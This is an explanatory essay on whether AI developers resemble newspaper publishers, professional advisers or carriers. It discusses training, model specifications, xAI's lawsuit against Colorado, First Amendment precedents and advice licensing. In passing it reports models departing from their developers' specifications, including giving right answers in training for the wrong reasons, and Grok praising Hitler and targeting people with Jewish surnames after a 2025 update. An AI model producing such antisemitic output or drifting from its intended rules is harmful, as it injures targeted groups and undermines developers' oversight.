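# AI assistants compared with newspapers and publishers: where the analogy holds and where it fails

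## What the comparison claims, and how a newspaper and an assistant are made

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, is a general-purpose system that responds in conversation to whatever a user asks. Its developer, the company that trains the underlying model, decides much about how the assistant answers, including what it refuses, what tone it takes and how it treats questions on which people disagree. Some developers and their defenders regard this work as a kind of publishing. In their view, a developer has editorial discretion, a publisher's freedom to decide what to include, leave out and emphasise, and in what voice. Critics instead compare the developer to a telephone company, a public utility, a manufacturer, or a professional adviser such as a doctor.

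The practical question for a developer is whether it may write its own views into its model's rules, as a newspaper's owner may set the paper's editorial line. Newspaper owners set the line openly. In February 2025 Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, announced that its opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other outlets. Kellman (2025) reported in *Washington Post owner Jeff Bezos says opinion pages will defend free market* that the paper's opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned rather than lead the change. Lowry (2025) defended Bezos, pointing out that owners normally determine a newspaper's editorial line.

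Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, claims the same liberty for AI companies. Barthold argues that selecting training data, setting a model's objectives and shaping its guardrails are all expressive choices, covered by the right to editorial control that the US Supreme Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*. An essay in the Ripon Forum makes the newspaper comparison directly, arguing that government should not regulate the truthfulness of an AI's output, just as it does not regulate that of an editorial page. How far the comparison holds depends partly on how each kind of text is produced.

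### From an owner's policy to a printed page

A newspaper starts with a policy. Eugene Meyer bought The Washington Post in 1933 and wrote seven principles for it two years later. In 2020 the paper still put them at the top of its published policies. They are very general (tell the truth, don't be an ally of any special interest) and don't mention particular stories.

Editors and reporters turn the policy into articles. At the Post, assignment editors work with reporters to develop story ideas and usually read the draft first. Copy editors often read it next, and senior editors oversee the day's report. How many people read a piece depends on its complexity, its sensitivity and the time left. Opinion editors also commission outsiders, traditionally including some who disagree with the paper. "Op-ed" is short for "opposite the editorial pages", and Michigan Public (2025) notes that such pieces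 often conflicted with the publisher's own line.

A lawyer may then read a risky story. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *A Reporter's Guide to Pre-Publication Review*, describes this vetting as a way to reduce legal risk, especially from libel suits. In the United States, a person suing for libel must show that the journalist was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement of fact. A politician or celebrity must prove "actual malice", meaning the journalist knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The lawyer reviews the story without reporting it again. A press lawyer writing for the Lenfest Institute admits that counsel must generally assume the reporter got the facts right.

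Every reader then gets the same text, apart from updates made to the website during the day. If the text is wrong, anyone can point to the sentence, and the paper can print a correction for the readers who saw the error. NHPBS's *What happens when a mistake is made?* says corrections should be about as prominent as the original story. People make choices at each of these stages, and normally someone other than the writer reads the exact words before the public does.

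### From a training corpus to an answer

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado, describes how the model behind an AI assistant is trained. Engineers first assemble a very large collection of text, the training corpus, choosing which sources to include. In pretraining, the model is given passages from this text with the last token (a word or part of a word) removed, and it predicts the missing token. Repeating this many times adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Given "We saw the Golden Gate Bridge on our trip to", a trained model may produce "San Francisco".

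People choose a model's training corpus, but they don't write its weights directly. Choosing a corpus is also not much like choosing stories for a front page. A newspaper with an editorial line can select stories narrowly, but xAI says developers want varied data because models trained on narrow data perform poorly.

The developer's preferences affect the model more directly in post-training, which shapes its tone, values and refusals. PPC Land (2026), summarising the later parts of xAI's complaint, describes two methods. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, high-quality set of examples. In reinforcement learning, people or automated systems reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

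Some developers write down their aims in a model specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The drafting resembles that of any large organisation's policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text, that any employee may propose a change, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the result. The Model Spec contains hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that bind everyone, and defaults that apply until a user or a business customer asks for something else.

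Developers also use a specification in training. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses Anthropic's principles to critique and revise its own responses. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and rank responses. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, therefore describe such a document as both a published statement of a company's values and a working control mechanism. A newspaper owner's memo also states values, but it takes effect only through people who read it and can refuse, as Shipley did.

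When someone opens the assistant, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's words. The developer may write one, and so may a business that builds a product on the model. In OpenAI's ranking of these sources of instruction, the company sets the outer limits, businesses steer their applications within them, and users direct the work in whatever room remains, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the October 2026 revision left this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

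The user's words can affect a given answer more than anything the developer wrote, whereas newspaper readers have no comparable influence on what the paper prints. For example, OpenAI says its model should generally supply insults when a user asks for a roast, although its default is to avoid abuse. Branum, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told The Deep View that an output combines two independent sets of editorial judgments, the developer's and the user's.

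The last step is sampling. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, the software draws one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can get differently worded answers. In ordinary use, no person reads the output before the user does. Friedl and Nicholas (2024), in *Regulating Large Language Models*, report from a meeting of 27 scholars and advocates that even with full access to a model's data and weights, it is nearly impossible to say with certainty why the model produced a particular output.

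A trained model can also behave in ways its developer didn't want. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs may not always match its constitution. OpenAI says its own models may depart from its Model Spec because training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation, and because a model may have given the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI treats accidental mis-training as a serious bug and changes either the model or the Model Spec. This corrects later outputs but does not by itself help someone who has already acted on a wrong answer, whereas a newspaper's correction would at least try to reach that person.

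A model specification is closer to Meyer's principles or Bezos's memo than to an article. The developer makes real choices, but they are general. A statistical process turns them into the assistant's exact words, whereas at a newspaper people do this.

### Where critics see a difference

Critics of the publisher analogy point to four features of assistants. An assistant holds a private conversation tailored to one person, while a newspaper gives all its readers the same text. People rely on an assistant's advice about a rash, a lease or a debt as they might rely on a professional's. A few assistants serve a large share of the population. No editor has reviewed what assistants produce.

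These differences have exceptions. Newspapers run advice columns, and some towns had only one paper. In a memo quoted in Pixel Envy's *Jeff Bezos Demands the WaPo Opinion Pages Focus*, Bezos wrote that a paper with a local monopoly might once have seen covering all views as a service. The lack of an editor can also count in the developer's favour. An article from the Free Speech Center argues that the chilling effect of lawsuits is arguably stronger for AI than for the press, because a developer cannot check every sentence in advance as a newspaper can, and the threat of being sued would push it towards blunt tools.

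### What comes with an analogy

Calling a developer a publisher amounts to asking that it be treated like one. Each rival comparison carries its own freedoms and duties. The table roughly outlines the usual American pattern, though discrimination law and private contracts qualify many of the entries.

| Institution | Who chooses the content? | Whom must it serve? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
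| Publisher | The publisher | Nobody in particular | The publisher, usually only if the injured person proves fault |
| Professional adviser | The adviser, within the client's aims and the profession's standards | Clients the adviser has accepted | The adviser, for careless or disloyal advice |
| Common carrier | The customer | Everyone, on equal terms | Mostly the sender of a message, seldom the carrier |
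| Public utility | Often no "content" at all; a regulator may set price, access or quality | Everyone in its area | The utility, for failures of service, often within limits |
| Manufactured product | The manufacturer, within safety rules | Nobody in particular | The seller, for injuries from a defect, often without proof of fault |

A developer would naturally like to have a publisher's control over content and a carrier's freedom from blame for it, but neither publishers nor carriers have both in full.

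*Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy* (Whitney, 2018) explains how arguments by analogy work and fail. The reasoning is that A does x and merits treatment y, so B, which also does x, merits y too. This inference fails if x was never the reason for y. An ice-cream shop may reprimand an employee for eating a sundae without permission, but a university that reprimanded a professor for the same act would look absurd. The inference also fails if a rival comparison fits equally well. Newspapers give people information, and the state may not force them to print a reply. Law schools also give people information when they host recruitment fairs for a limited number of employers, but the Supreme Court accepted a requirement that they admit military recruiters. A search engine resembles both newspapers and law schools, and a court cannot give it both treatments.

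Goldman, in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, objected that finding flaws in the analogy does not settle the constitutional question. That is fair, but it also applies to Whitney's opponents, because a strong resemblance to a newspaper should not settle the question by itself either. One still has to ask why publishers have their freedom, and whether that reason holds when a model composes the sentences.

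### What the state may demand and what a developer should choose

In the United States, the legal dispute is mainly about the First Amendment, which restrains the government, not private companies. A user whose assistant refuses to argue for a position therefore has no First Amendment claim against the developer, though the developer may have one against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech and the Regulation of Social Media Content* explains that a law altering a company's editorial choices could face strict scrutiny if courts treat the company like a news editor. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

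xAI sought that protection in April 2026. The Colorado law it challenged, as it then stood, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation. xAI argued that compliance would force it to bend Grok's output to the state's viewpoint. Even a complete victory for the publisher analogy would leave government something to do, however. McMullan and Frazier, who think the First Amendment protects the value-laden parts of a model specification, still expect that a state could make developers publish the document, and that government could decline to buy models whose specifications it dislikes.

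What a developer ought to choose is a separate question, and it also arises in countries that have no First Amendment. A newspaper, for example, can adopt an ethical standard close to one the state may not impose. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Yet The Washington Post, in its own rules, counts a story as unfair if the people it covers had no chance to answer the claims about them.

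The dispute over Bezos's memo also illustrates that a newspaper can have a legal right to be partisan and still be wrong to exercise it. Techdirt's *Jeff Bezos Frees WaPo Opinion Pages Of The Personal Liberty* attacks the decision while granting that he had every right to make it. Marty Baron, a former editor of The Washington Post, accused Bezos of acting out of fear for his other businesses. Meyer's fifth principle holds that a newspaper's duty is to its readers and the public, not to its owners' private interests.

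Developers have not agreed on this. xAI claims editorial freedom in a complaint that opens by warning that whoever owns the dominant models can quietly alter what counts as truth. It presents Grok as the remedy, but the freedom it claims would equally protect an owner who made such alterations. OpenAI says it keeps few rules that could limit intellectual freedom because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure. It adds that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI chose to hold back in this way without any American court requiring it, and it could change its mind.

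## The case that building a model is an editorial choice

The publisher argument has three steps:

1. Selecting and arranging material is expression, even when other people wrote the material.
2. A developer selects and arranges in this sense when it chooses training data, sets the aims of training and decides what the model will refuse.
3. The state therefore may not dictate those choices, least of all to get a balance of views that it prefers.

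Barthold, of the think tank TechFreedom, defends all three steps. Inserra states the second most boldly in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He calls a developer's decisions "functionally identical" to those a newspaper's editorial board makes when it chooses the paper's positions, guest articles and wording on controversial subjects. xAI made the same argument in the first count of its suit against Colorado.

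The first step is the best supported, at least in the United States. It rests on half a century of court decisions, which the Supreme Court summarised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

### Why selecting counts as speech

The line of cases begins with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which struck down Florida's right-of-reply law. The law's supporters made an argument that people now make about AI. When the states ratified the First Amendment in 1791, many newspapers were fiercely partisan, but printing was cheap, so the press as a whole offered a broad range of opinion. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) quotes the Court's summary of this history. The supporters said that by the 1970s, newspaper chains and one-paper towns had ended the competition among newspapers, and that a right of reply would restore some of it.

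The Court did not deny that ownership had become concentrated. It reasoned that a right of access has to be enforced, and that if the government enforces it, the government is overriding editors. It thought a responsible press was desirable but held that the law could not compel one. So proving that a few developers dominate the AI market would not, by itself, defeat the publisher argument in an American court.

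One well-known exception dates from 1969, when the Court let the government require balanced coverage from broadcasters on the ground that broadcast frequencies were scarce. Barthold thinks that reasoning was wrong even then, and assistants don't use broadcast frequencies anyway. The rule in *Tornillo* is also distinctively American. French law has given people named in newspapers a right of reply since the nineteenth century, and France still has a free press.

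A newspaper writes or commissions most of what it prints, whereas an assistant's developer starts from a huge amount of other people's text. *Hurley* (1995) helps the developer here. Massachusetts had required the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march with its own message. The Court sided with the organisers, although they let in nearly everyone else and the parade had no single theme. Barthold reads the case very broadly, to mean that the organisers would have been protected even if they had let everybody march.

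*Moody* applied these cases to social media. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts, and the Texas law forbade doing so because of a post's viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage are compilations of the kind that editors make. A platform that excludes only a few messages has the same protection as one that excludes many. Texas had said openly that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints, and the Supreme Court thought the law would probably fail even a less demanding test than strict scrutiny because that aim was improper.

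The Court struck down neither law, however. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered, and it said that carrying direct messages might involve too little editorial choice to create an expressive product. It also distinguished requiring a platform to explain a decision from requiring it to change one. When a law requires an explanation, a court asks whether that requirement unduly burdens expression.

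Barthold concedes in a footnote that the passage on feeds was not strictly necessary to the ruling, but notes that a majority wrote it specifically to guide the lower courts. That seems right, and a lower court would be unwise to ignore it. Still, the majority was describing companies that compile other people's posts. An assistant composes new sentences in reply to one person, so it is neither a feed nor a messaging service. (Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, separately raised doubts about choices that an AI system makes.)

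The Court also stated a limit that defenders of AI companies mention less often. Forcing a business to accommodate someone else's views raises a First Amendment problem only if it would alter the business's own expression. This is why the law schools lost their case over military recruiters. The second step of the argument therefore has to show that a developer is more like the parade organizers than the law schools.

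### What a developer selects

The best evidence for the second step comes from post-training, because someone has to decide what an ideal answer looks like in the training examples. xAI gives the example of a user who asks whether *Marbury v. Madison*, a founding case of American constitutional law, was rightly decided. Someone must choose whether the answer should cite every relevant authority or only the main ones. In reinforcement learning, developers also write the rubrics that human raters use to rank answers, and companies may differ on whether to reward or penalise bluntness on a sensitive subject.

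This looks like editing because people read sentences and judge them by a house standard, although the sentences are examples rather than the ones a user will see.

xAI also offers a deliberately simplified illustration. Suppose a model links the basketball player Nikola Jokić to the word "basketball" with a weight of 0.6, and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander with a weight of 0.3. Asked who the best player is, it names Jokić. A developer from Oklahoma City, where Gilgeous-Alexander plays, could train the model on slanted data until the second number reached 0.9 and the answer changed. Real models don't keep their opinions in single numbers like this, but a developer can certainly train a preference into a model on purpose.

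System prompts are easier to compare with a newsroom's rules, because they are in plain English. The prompts for Grok 4.1 contained instructions that an editor could have written for a team of reporters. They told the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased. They also told it that it could disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question, and that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated.

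The argument's weak point is its breadth. xAI says that *every* choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act. It counts filters that scan finished outputs for phone numbers or weapons instructions among its value judgments, and Barthold likewise counts removing hacking instructions as an editorial choice. Some of these choices do express values. But a newspaper also makes many decisions that nobody would call editorial, such as those about its printing presses or its subscribers' data, and the publisher argument needs a way to distinguish the two kinds.

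xAI has another kind of evidence, which is that different developers' models answer the same question differently. It points to a comparison in which only Grok and one other system disagreed that complete gun or handgun bans had reduced murder rates in some countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refuses to discuss Taiwan or gives the Chinese government's position. Google's image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers of the 1940s. It's hard to explain DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan without someone having chosen them.

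Other differences prove much less. A blogger told four assistants that a petrol station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get petrol for the car. Grok said to drive, and the others said to walk. Because some of them mentioned saving fuel, xAI infers that its competitors have built in an environmental bias. A simpler explanation is that the other assistants got the puzzle wrong, since the car has to be at the pump. Nobody cites a newspaper's mistakes as evidence of its editorial line. A difference between two models doesn't show that an answer reflects a developer's choice unless the answer can be traced to an instruction, a rubric or a selection of data.

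In a passage that Inserra quotes, Greg Lukianoff, who leads the free-speech group FIRE, instead calls AI systems in some sense "the new libraries" and warns against giving them an incentive to say what is legally safe rather than what is true. This comparison supports keeping the state away from outputs, but it is hard to reconcile with the comparison to an editorial board, because readers don't normally take a library's books as statements of the librarian's opinions. If an assistant is more like a library, the main interest at stake may be the reader's access to information (the listener's right) rather than the developer's expression.

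### xAI's case against Colorado

The publisher argument has had its most direct test so far in Colorado. xAI challenged the state's Senate Bill 24-205, which applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, or legal or essential government services. A developer had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, tell its business customers about the known risks, publish a summary of how it managed those risks, and notify the Attorney General within 90 days of learning that its system had probably caused discrimination.

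To argue that complying with Colorado's AI Act would change Grok's output, xAI listed methods that researchers propose for reducing bias. One is to balance the training data, for example by pairing "he worked as an engineer" with "she worked as an engineer". Others alter the system prompt or the reinforcement learning. xAI also argued that Colorado was penalising one side of a political argument and excusing the other, because the law exempts uses of AI that increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, lists three further claims, on interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection, that did not depend on the newspaper comparison.

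The exemption is a problem for Colorado because American courts are especially hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint. Inserra notes that the state had already lost *303 Creative* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create messages the designer disagreed with.

But the newspaper comparison is weakest in the situations this law covered. An employer who screens job applications with Grok is making hiring decisions, not reading published opinion. A newspaper has to obey employment law too when it hires. Barthold accepts that a state could ban using a language model for racially discriminatory hiring, and adds that such hiring is already illegal.

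xAI had a reasonable reply, which was that the law reached well beyond the hiring decision itself. The definition of a "substantial factor" covered any content that someone used as a basis for the decision. On xAI's reading that included a list of interview questions, or a spreadsheet of applicants' law schools and grades. Existing civil-rights laws, it argued, already dealt with intentional discrimination without touching speech. Inserra adds that a developer can't foresee every misuse, so it would restrict lawful answers as a precaution.

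Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should have the duty. A duty on the employer affects one hiring decision, while a duty on the developer may change the answers everyone gets, including people who only wanted to discuss discrimination. That is a good reason to write such laws narrowly, but it does not show that a model's scoring of job applicants deserves the same protection as a newspaper's opinion page.

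On April 24, 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court against state regulation of AI. Lawyers' accounts of the Department's grounds differ somewhat. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* stresses discrimination by race, sex and religion, while Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* also lists compelled speech. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of coercing companies into making "harmful products" that promote a far-left worldview. "Products" is an odd word for a supporter of the publisher argument, since sellers of products generally have less freedom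 than publishers.

Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both xAI and Colorado's Attorney General, so the pause is not evidence that either side was right. On May 14, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, whose main duties begin on January 1, 2027.

Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the law no longer imposes a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination or requires annual impact assessments. Developers must instead tell business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it (so far as they know) and where it falls short. A business that uses the system for an important decision must give notice and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. On request, it must also offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable.

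Colorado adopted final rules in late November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then had 28 days to seek an injunction, and that the Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. In early December the 28 days had not yet passed, and the court had not decided whether designing Grok is a protected editorial activity. If xAI doesn't file, the court may never decide that question in this case.

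If xAI does continue, its argument will be harder to make. A duty to explain an automated decision doesn't control what Grok says about race or anything else. xAI has argued that compelled disclosure is also compelled speech, and it challenged the old law's disclosure rules in a separate count. But *Moody* treats duties to explain as a separate question, and in a similar dispute in California, a federal court refused xAI an injunction against a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. That refusal was not a final judgment, but it suggests that the freedom to choose training data does not include the freedom to keep the choice secret.

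xAI also failed to stop a Minnesota law against AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from clothed ones. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, so this defeat reveals little about the editorial argument. xAI has appealed.

### The state as buyer

The federal government has its own preferences about what models output. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "preventing woke AI in the federal government". It requires language models used by federal agencies to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to favour what it calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

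Barthold thinks this order might be constitutional, because a government may control its own speech, including speech it adopts from private suppliers. Barthold would consider it plainly unlawful for a president to impose the same rule on all language models. The same distinction applies to print. A government department may choose which newspapers to buy for its staff, or hire a writer to produce a leaflet that says what the department wants, but it may not tell a newspaper what to print for everyone else.

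The distinction is sound, but it is harder to apply when a developer sells one model to everybody, because retraining the model to satisfy a federal agency could also change the answers private users get. A separate system prompt for government customers would avoid much of this problem. In a 2013 case about grants to health organisations, the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on the work it pays for, but may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside that work. A purchasing rule that covers only the version an agency buys is consistent with this principle. Refusing to buy from a developer because of how its public assistant discusses politics would probably violate it.

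Developers have a commercial reason to accept such conditions even if a court might reject them. xAI, for example, has an agreement that makes Grok available across federal agencies and another with a federal defence agency. A government may therefore be able to pay a developer to change its model even when it can't order the change.

### Why people accept a newspaper with a line

The moral case for editorial freedom doesn't depend on the First Amendment. Most people accept that a newspaper may have a political line, even one they dislike, so it seems fair to ask why an AI developer should have less freedom.

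Three conditions seem to explain much of this tolerance. First, the paper is open about its editorial line. Regular readers know roughly where it stands, and Bezos announced his change to The Washington Post's opinion pages. Second, editorials appear as the paper's own opinion, on a page that readers recognise as opinion, so readers can discount them. Third, the paper is one of many, which is partly why the partisan newspapers of 1791 were acceptable. A paper that met none of these conditions, such as a town's only paper hiding its owner's politics in factual content like the weather forecast, would get much less sympathy.

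Assistants partly meet the condition of openness. xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish their model specifications. These documents often reveal more about the intended rules than a newspaper reveals about its daily news meeting. But many of the value judgments that xAI describes are made in rubrics and example answers, which users don't normally see. xAI is also fighting laws that would make developers disclose more. It can consistently favour openness and oppose compulsory disclosure, but then it ought to disclose more voluntarily.

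Knowing the editorial line is also less useful to an assistant's user than to a newspaper's reader. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) recounts a New York Times report that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, repeatedly intervened to adjust Grok for users who wanted it to be more right-wing. Musk did this publicly, which counts in his favour. A July 2025 update was announced as making Grok unafraid of politically incorrect claims. Shortly afterwards Grok praised Adolf Hitler and singled out people with Jewish surnames, which few users could have predicted from the announcement. It then went offline for a time.

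Assistants identify opinions as their publisher's own less clearly than newspapers do. Grok's answers carry Grok's name, but they aren't labelled as xAI's opinions. xAI says it built Grok to answer only to evidence and reason, and someone who believes this has no reason to discount Grok's answer about gun control as they would an editorial. A general-purpose assistant also answers questions about recipes, taxes and immigration in the same voice, without marking where it moves from fact to a judgment the developer has trained in.

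Users can choose among several assistants, which differ noticeably on some political questions. This supports the developers' case, but how strongly depends on how competitive the market is and whether people compare answers.

An assistant with a declared purpose would do better on all three counts. Barthold imagines an AI tutor devoted to mathematics, chemistry, Augustine, Aquinas and Dante, for parents who want a religious education for their children. Those parents would know the tutor's outlook and would have chosen it over other tutors for that reason. The comparison with a partisan paper therefore works well for specialised assistants that advertise their outlook, but less well for a general-purpose assistant whose developer builds in political views without disclosing them.

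### When a developer promises neutrality

Most large developers don't claim a political line. xAI says its model should not promote any political agenda. Anthropic changed Claude's system prompts in November 2025 in the name of political even-handedness, after criticism that Claude was too liberal. It may seem strange for a company to promise its users neutrality and then tell a court that it is expressing a viewpoint.

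xAI comes close to doing exactly this. It describes its pursuit of truth as disinterested, and later in the same complaint it calls its choices a "viewpoint-driven philosophy" about how to develop AI.

A developer's aim to be neutral is probably not a serious problem for this argument in American law. *Hurley* protected parade organisers who had no particular message, and *Moody* protects a platform that carries almost everything. Neutrality is also a policy that someone has to interpret. A news agency that sells reports to papers of every political colour still decides what counts as news and which words are fair, and nobody thinks the state may take over those decisions. Two developers who both promise even-handedness can still disagree about whether a question has two reasonable sides, so each makes an editorial choice when it decides where to be neutral.

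The ethical difficulty is more serious. A promise of neutrality gives people a reason to rely on an assistant's answers, which makes a hidden slant worse. A newspaper that calls itself conservative wrongs nobody by being conservative, but if a news agency promised impartial reports and quietly favoured one party, its customers could fairly say they were deceived. So a developer that promises neutrality keeps its legal freedom from the state but gives up part of the moral freedom that a partisan paper has. It can't answer a complaint about bias by saying that editors are entitled to their views. It has to show either that the answer was fair or that it is trying to fix the problem.

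### Has the law come to favour editors too much?

Mei accepts most of the publisher argument as a description of American law but objects to what the law has become. Drawing partly on founding-era dictionaries, Mei finds two values in the First Amendment: the circulation of information and the speaker's freedom to decide what to say. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has increasingly favoured the second, in the form of editorial autonomy. Mei therefore expects courts to protect AI-generated content, even where it does documented harm, and to reject most laws on how platforms must moderate.

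Mei thinks this has serious drawbacks. States have passed laws to protect children from manipulative systems and elections from large-scale deception, and companies can now challenge many of these laws as interference with editorial judgment. If the challenges keep succeeding, the First Amendment becomes something like a general veto on regulation. Mei wants a new theory that accounts for automated production and concentrated power over communication.

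In *Moody*, the Court replies that it also wants the public to hear a wide range of views, but that the Constitution pursues this goal by stopping the government from tilting the debate. Barthold calls proposals to equalise access to the media "media socialism", and asks both left and right to imagine their opponents writing the rules for AI. Inserra makes a similar point about Texas, whose AI law was inspired by Colorado's and may lead developers to restrict their models to please a different set of officials.

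Mei's own evidence gives this reply some support. The article opens by listing ways the federal government has recently punished speech it disliked, including barring the Associated Press from press events because it would not adopt the administration's preferred place names. A government that does this to a news agency would be a poor supervisor of an assistant's political opinions.

That is a strong reason not to let the state choose a model's views, but a much weaker reason to reject every rule that a developer finds inconvenient. Requiring a summary of training data or a human review of a refused loan doesn't interfere with the developer's views. In *Turner* (1994), the Court agreed that cable companies exercise editorial discretion, yet when the case returned in 1997, it upheld a rule making them carry local television stations. It accepted that the rule protected free local broadcasting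 and was not a way of favouring particular opinions. Similarly, a developer may be an editor and still lose a case if the state's purpose has nothing to do with the views its model expresses.

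## The case that an assistant is a professional adviser

States have long regulated doctors, lawyers and other professionals to protect people from bad advice. Some critics of the publisher comparison think an assistant belongs among these professionals because people rely on its advice, even about a death in the family. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, attribute this reliance largely to convenience: an assistant covers every field, costs little, is always available and seems not to judge.

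If an assistant is like a professional adviser, its developer's politics have little place in its answers. A surgeon may campaign for a party, but a patient who asks about a hernia shouldn't have to hear about it. An adviser can still discuss politics when it is relevant. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer raise moral, social and political factors that bear on the client's situation, such as how a lawsuit will look in a small town, but the client decides what the lawyer is trying to achieve. A newspaper has no client whose goals it must serve, so its owner can set its aims.

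That ethical point holds in any country, but the rules on who may give advice vary widely. In England and Wales anyone may give ordinary legal advice, although only authorised people may conduct litigation for someone else. American states are generally much stricter.

### Where publishing ends and advising begins

The best-known American attempt to draw this line came from a dispute over stock newsletters. Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advice company and had several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. In 1981 the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters that told subscribers which stocks to buy, sell or hold. The main newsletter's subscriber count ranged from 3,000 to 19,000. The SEC went to court to stop him.

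In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that Lowe could keep publishing his investment newsletters, but they gave two different reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which exempts genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". He read the Act as covering people who give advice fitted to a particular client, but Lowe's newsletters recommended the same specific stocks to every reader. The majority therefore did not decide the constitutional question.

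Justice White did address the First Amendment question, in a concurring opinion that two other justices joined. Under his test, someone practises a profession when they take a client's affairs "personally in hand" and purport to exercise judgment for that client in light of the client's needs and circumstances. The state may then require a licence, because the speech is incidental to practising the profession. Without that personal connection, a licensing rule restricts speaking or publishing as such, and the First Amendment applies.

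Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a tenant can leave before a lease ends. The assistant explains that it usually depends first on the lease, that landlords in many American states must make a reasonable effort to find a new tenant, and that people called up for military service have special rights. This is publishing under White's test, because anyone who typed the question might get much the same answer, and a newspaper could print it.

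The user then uploads her lease and asks what she should do. She says that she lives in Chicago, has five months left at $1,900 a month, and starts a job in Denver on March 1. Her landlord has already refused to release her. The assistant points to a subletting clause, recommends proposing a replacement tenant before she gives notice, and writes a letter for her to send. If a person had written this for her, it would fall near the centre of White's definition.

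Two parts of White's definition fit an assistant awkwardly. He wrote of someone who *purports* to exercise judgment for a client, and an assistant's answer may end with a disclaimer that it is no substitute for a lawyer. That disclaimer probably shouldn't count for much when the rest of the answer is a recommendation and a finished letter. The harder problem is that White had in mind a speaker with direct knowledge of the client's circumstances. The software has processed this tenant's lease, but nobody at the developer knows that she exists, so the test describes the company poorly even though it describes the output well.

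Lowe's newsletter also advertised a telephone hotline, which is a closer precedent for an assistant than the newsletter. The trial court allowed the newsletters but barred Lowe from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. He did not contest the hotline ban in the Supreme Court. Lowe was therefore treated as a publisher when he printed his opinions about shares, but as an unlicensed adviser when he gave the same opinions by telephone. An assistant can move between these roles within a single conversation.

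Newspapers also have something in between, the advice columnist. A columnist answers one reader's letter about one marriage, so the advice is personal in content, but the columnist prints it for everybody, usually can't ask a follow-up question, and writes partly to entertain. People don't generally think columnists need a licence. Bertina and Shakeri cite a preregistered study in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from well-known columns with the columnists' own. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, empathetic and helpful, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human. They didn't have to live with the advice they rated, so their ratings are better evidence of its appeal than of its quality.

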